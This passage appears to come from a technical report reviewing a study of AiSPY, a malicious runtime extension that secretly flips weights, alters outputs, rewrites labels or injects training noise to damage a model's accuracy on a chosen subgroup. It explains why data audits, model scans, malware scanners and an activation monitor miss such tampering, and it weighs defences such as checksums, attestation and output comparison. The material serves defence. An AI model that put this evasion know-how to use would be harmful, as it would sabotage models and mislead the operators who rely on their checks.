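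### What a runtime compromise already grants

These success rates are not very remarkable, given how much control the attacker's software has. Software that can rewrite a model's output scores can return any answer, so a rate of 99% mainly measures how well the detector recognises the group. Software that can flip 25 signs could also set every weight to zero. The study contributes by showing that an extension can do selective damage with an ordinary user's privileges and without knowing the victim's weights or training data in advance.

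An extension's access also depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime, the main one in the study, lets extensions read and change gradients and weights during training. An extension for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, receives only the numbers its own step needs. For the noise attack, Rahaman and colleagues assume the attacker can change the training code, as a trusted engineer or the supplier of a compromised library could. Such an attacker could sabotage the model in many simpler ways.

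As a precedent, they cite the compromise of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models. Their text dates it to 2024, but their reference list gives the correct year, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, reported the attack on 24 March 2026, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected.

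PyPI, the public repository that distributed the package, quarantined it within hours. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malicious code stole cloud credentials and other access keys, and people discovered it because a bug crashed their machines. The incident shows that attackers can get code into widely used AI software, but it is not an example of tampering with a model. Stolen credentials may be worth more to most criminals than a wrong prediction.

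### Why data audits and model scans miss the tampering

A data audit examines the stored training set, and a model scan examines the saved weights. Neither looks at what happens in memory while the model trains or runs:

| Tampering | Stored training data | Saved model file | The same file on a trusted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights flipped in memory | Clean | Clean | Works normally |
| Output scores altered | Clean | Clean | Works normally |
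| Labels rewritten during training | Clean | Contains the damage | Fails on the subgroup |
| Noise added late in training | Clean | Contains the damage | May be slightly less accurate |

In the first two cases, a scan finds nothing because the file is undamaged. In the other two, the file is damaged but contains no trigger or malicious code for a scanner to find, and no undamaged version exists for comparison. Testing the model on correctly labelled examples from the chosen subgroup would reveal the errors caused by the rewritten labels.

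Five malware scanners also failed to flag AiSPY. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the scanners' public rules did not cover this kind of program, so the test shows a gap in the rules rather than a limit on what scanners could detect. A monitor that used timing and summaries of the model's activations did no better than guessing.

### Checking packages, weights and runtimes

A digital signature on a package proves that someone with the publisher's key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show what the package does, and it may offer no protection if an attacker takes over the publishing process. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that attackers probably took over LiteLLM's publishing process.

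Reproducible builds would have been more useful in that case. They let anyone build a package from its public source code and check that the result is identical to the published version. According to VPNCentral, security researchers found the malicious code in the packages on PyPI but not in the public source, so a build from that source would not have matched the published packages. This would have protected users only if someone had made the comparison before they installed the package. The method also fails if the public source is malicious. It does not yet cover the optimised versions of a model that a runtime creates for each type of chip, because these have no standard form to compare against.

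Checksums, such as the cryptographic hashes described earlier for training files, can also detect changes to weights. Even one flipped bit changes the hash, so flipping fewer bits does not help an attacker avoid detection. The operator has to check the copy in the GPU's memory repeatedly while the model runs, since a memory fault leaves the file on disk intact. Each check reads every weight once, as many language models do for each token they generate. Separate, trusted software should compute the hash, because a compromised runtime could report the expected value. Checksums cannot detect sabotage during training, because the first hash is computed after the weights have been damaged.

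With attestation, trusted hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result, so a customer can verify that a remote server started with an approved version. Attestation would detect an unapproved extension, but it would not detect a malicious one that the operator had approved by mistake, or bits that flip later.

Comparing outputs tests what the system actually does. The operator sends the same inputs to a second runtime, preferably from another supplier and on different hardware, and looks for disagreements. If tampering changes the answers to a share s of inputs, the chance of catching at least one in n random comparisons is

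1 − (1 − s)^n

The AiSPY experiments divided the data into 40 groups, so an average group contains 2.5% of the inputs. Comparing the two systems on 100 random inputs would detect tampering with such a group about 92% of the time. If the group contained only 0.1% of the inputs, 100 comparisons would detect the tampering less than 10% of the time, and the operator would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. The check fails if both systems use the same compromised extension.

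Rahaman and colleagues suggest a similar check for training, in which a second system repeats a sample of the training steps, but they have not tested it. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the operator has to allow small discrepancies without letting an attack through. Noise ten times as large as the normal spread of the gradients should be easy to detect. The check would catch rewritten labels only if the repeated steps included the targeted group and the second system read the labels from the original data.
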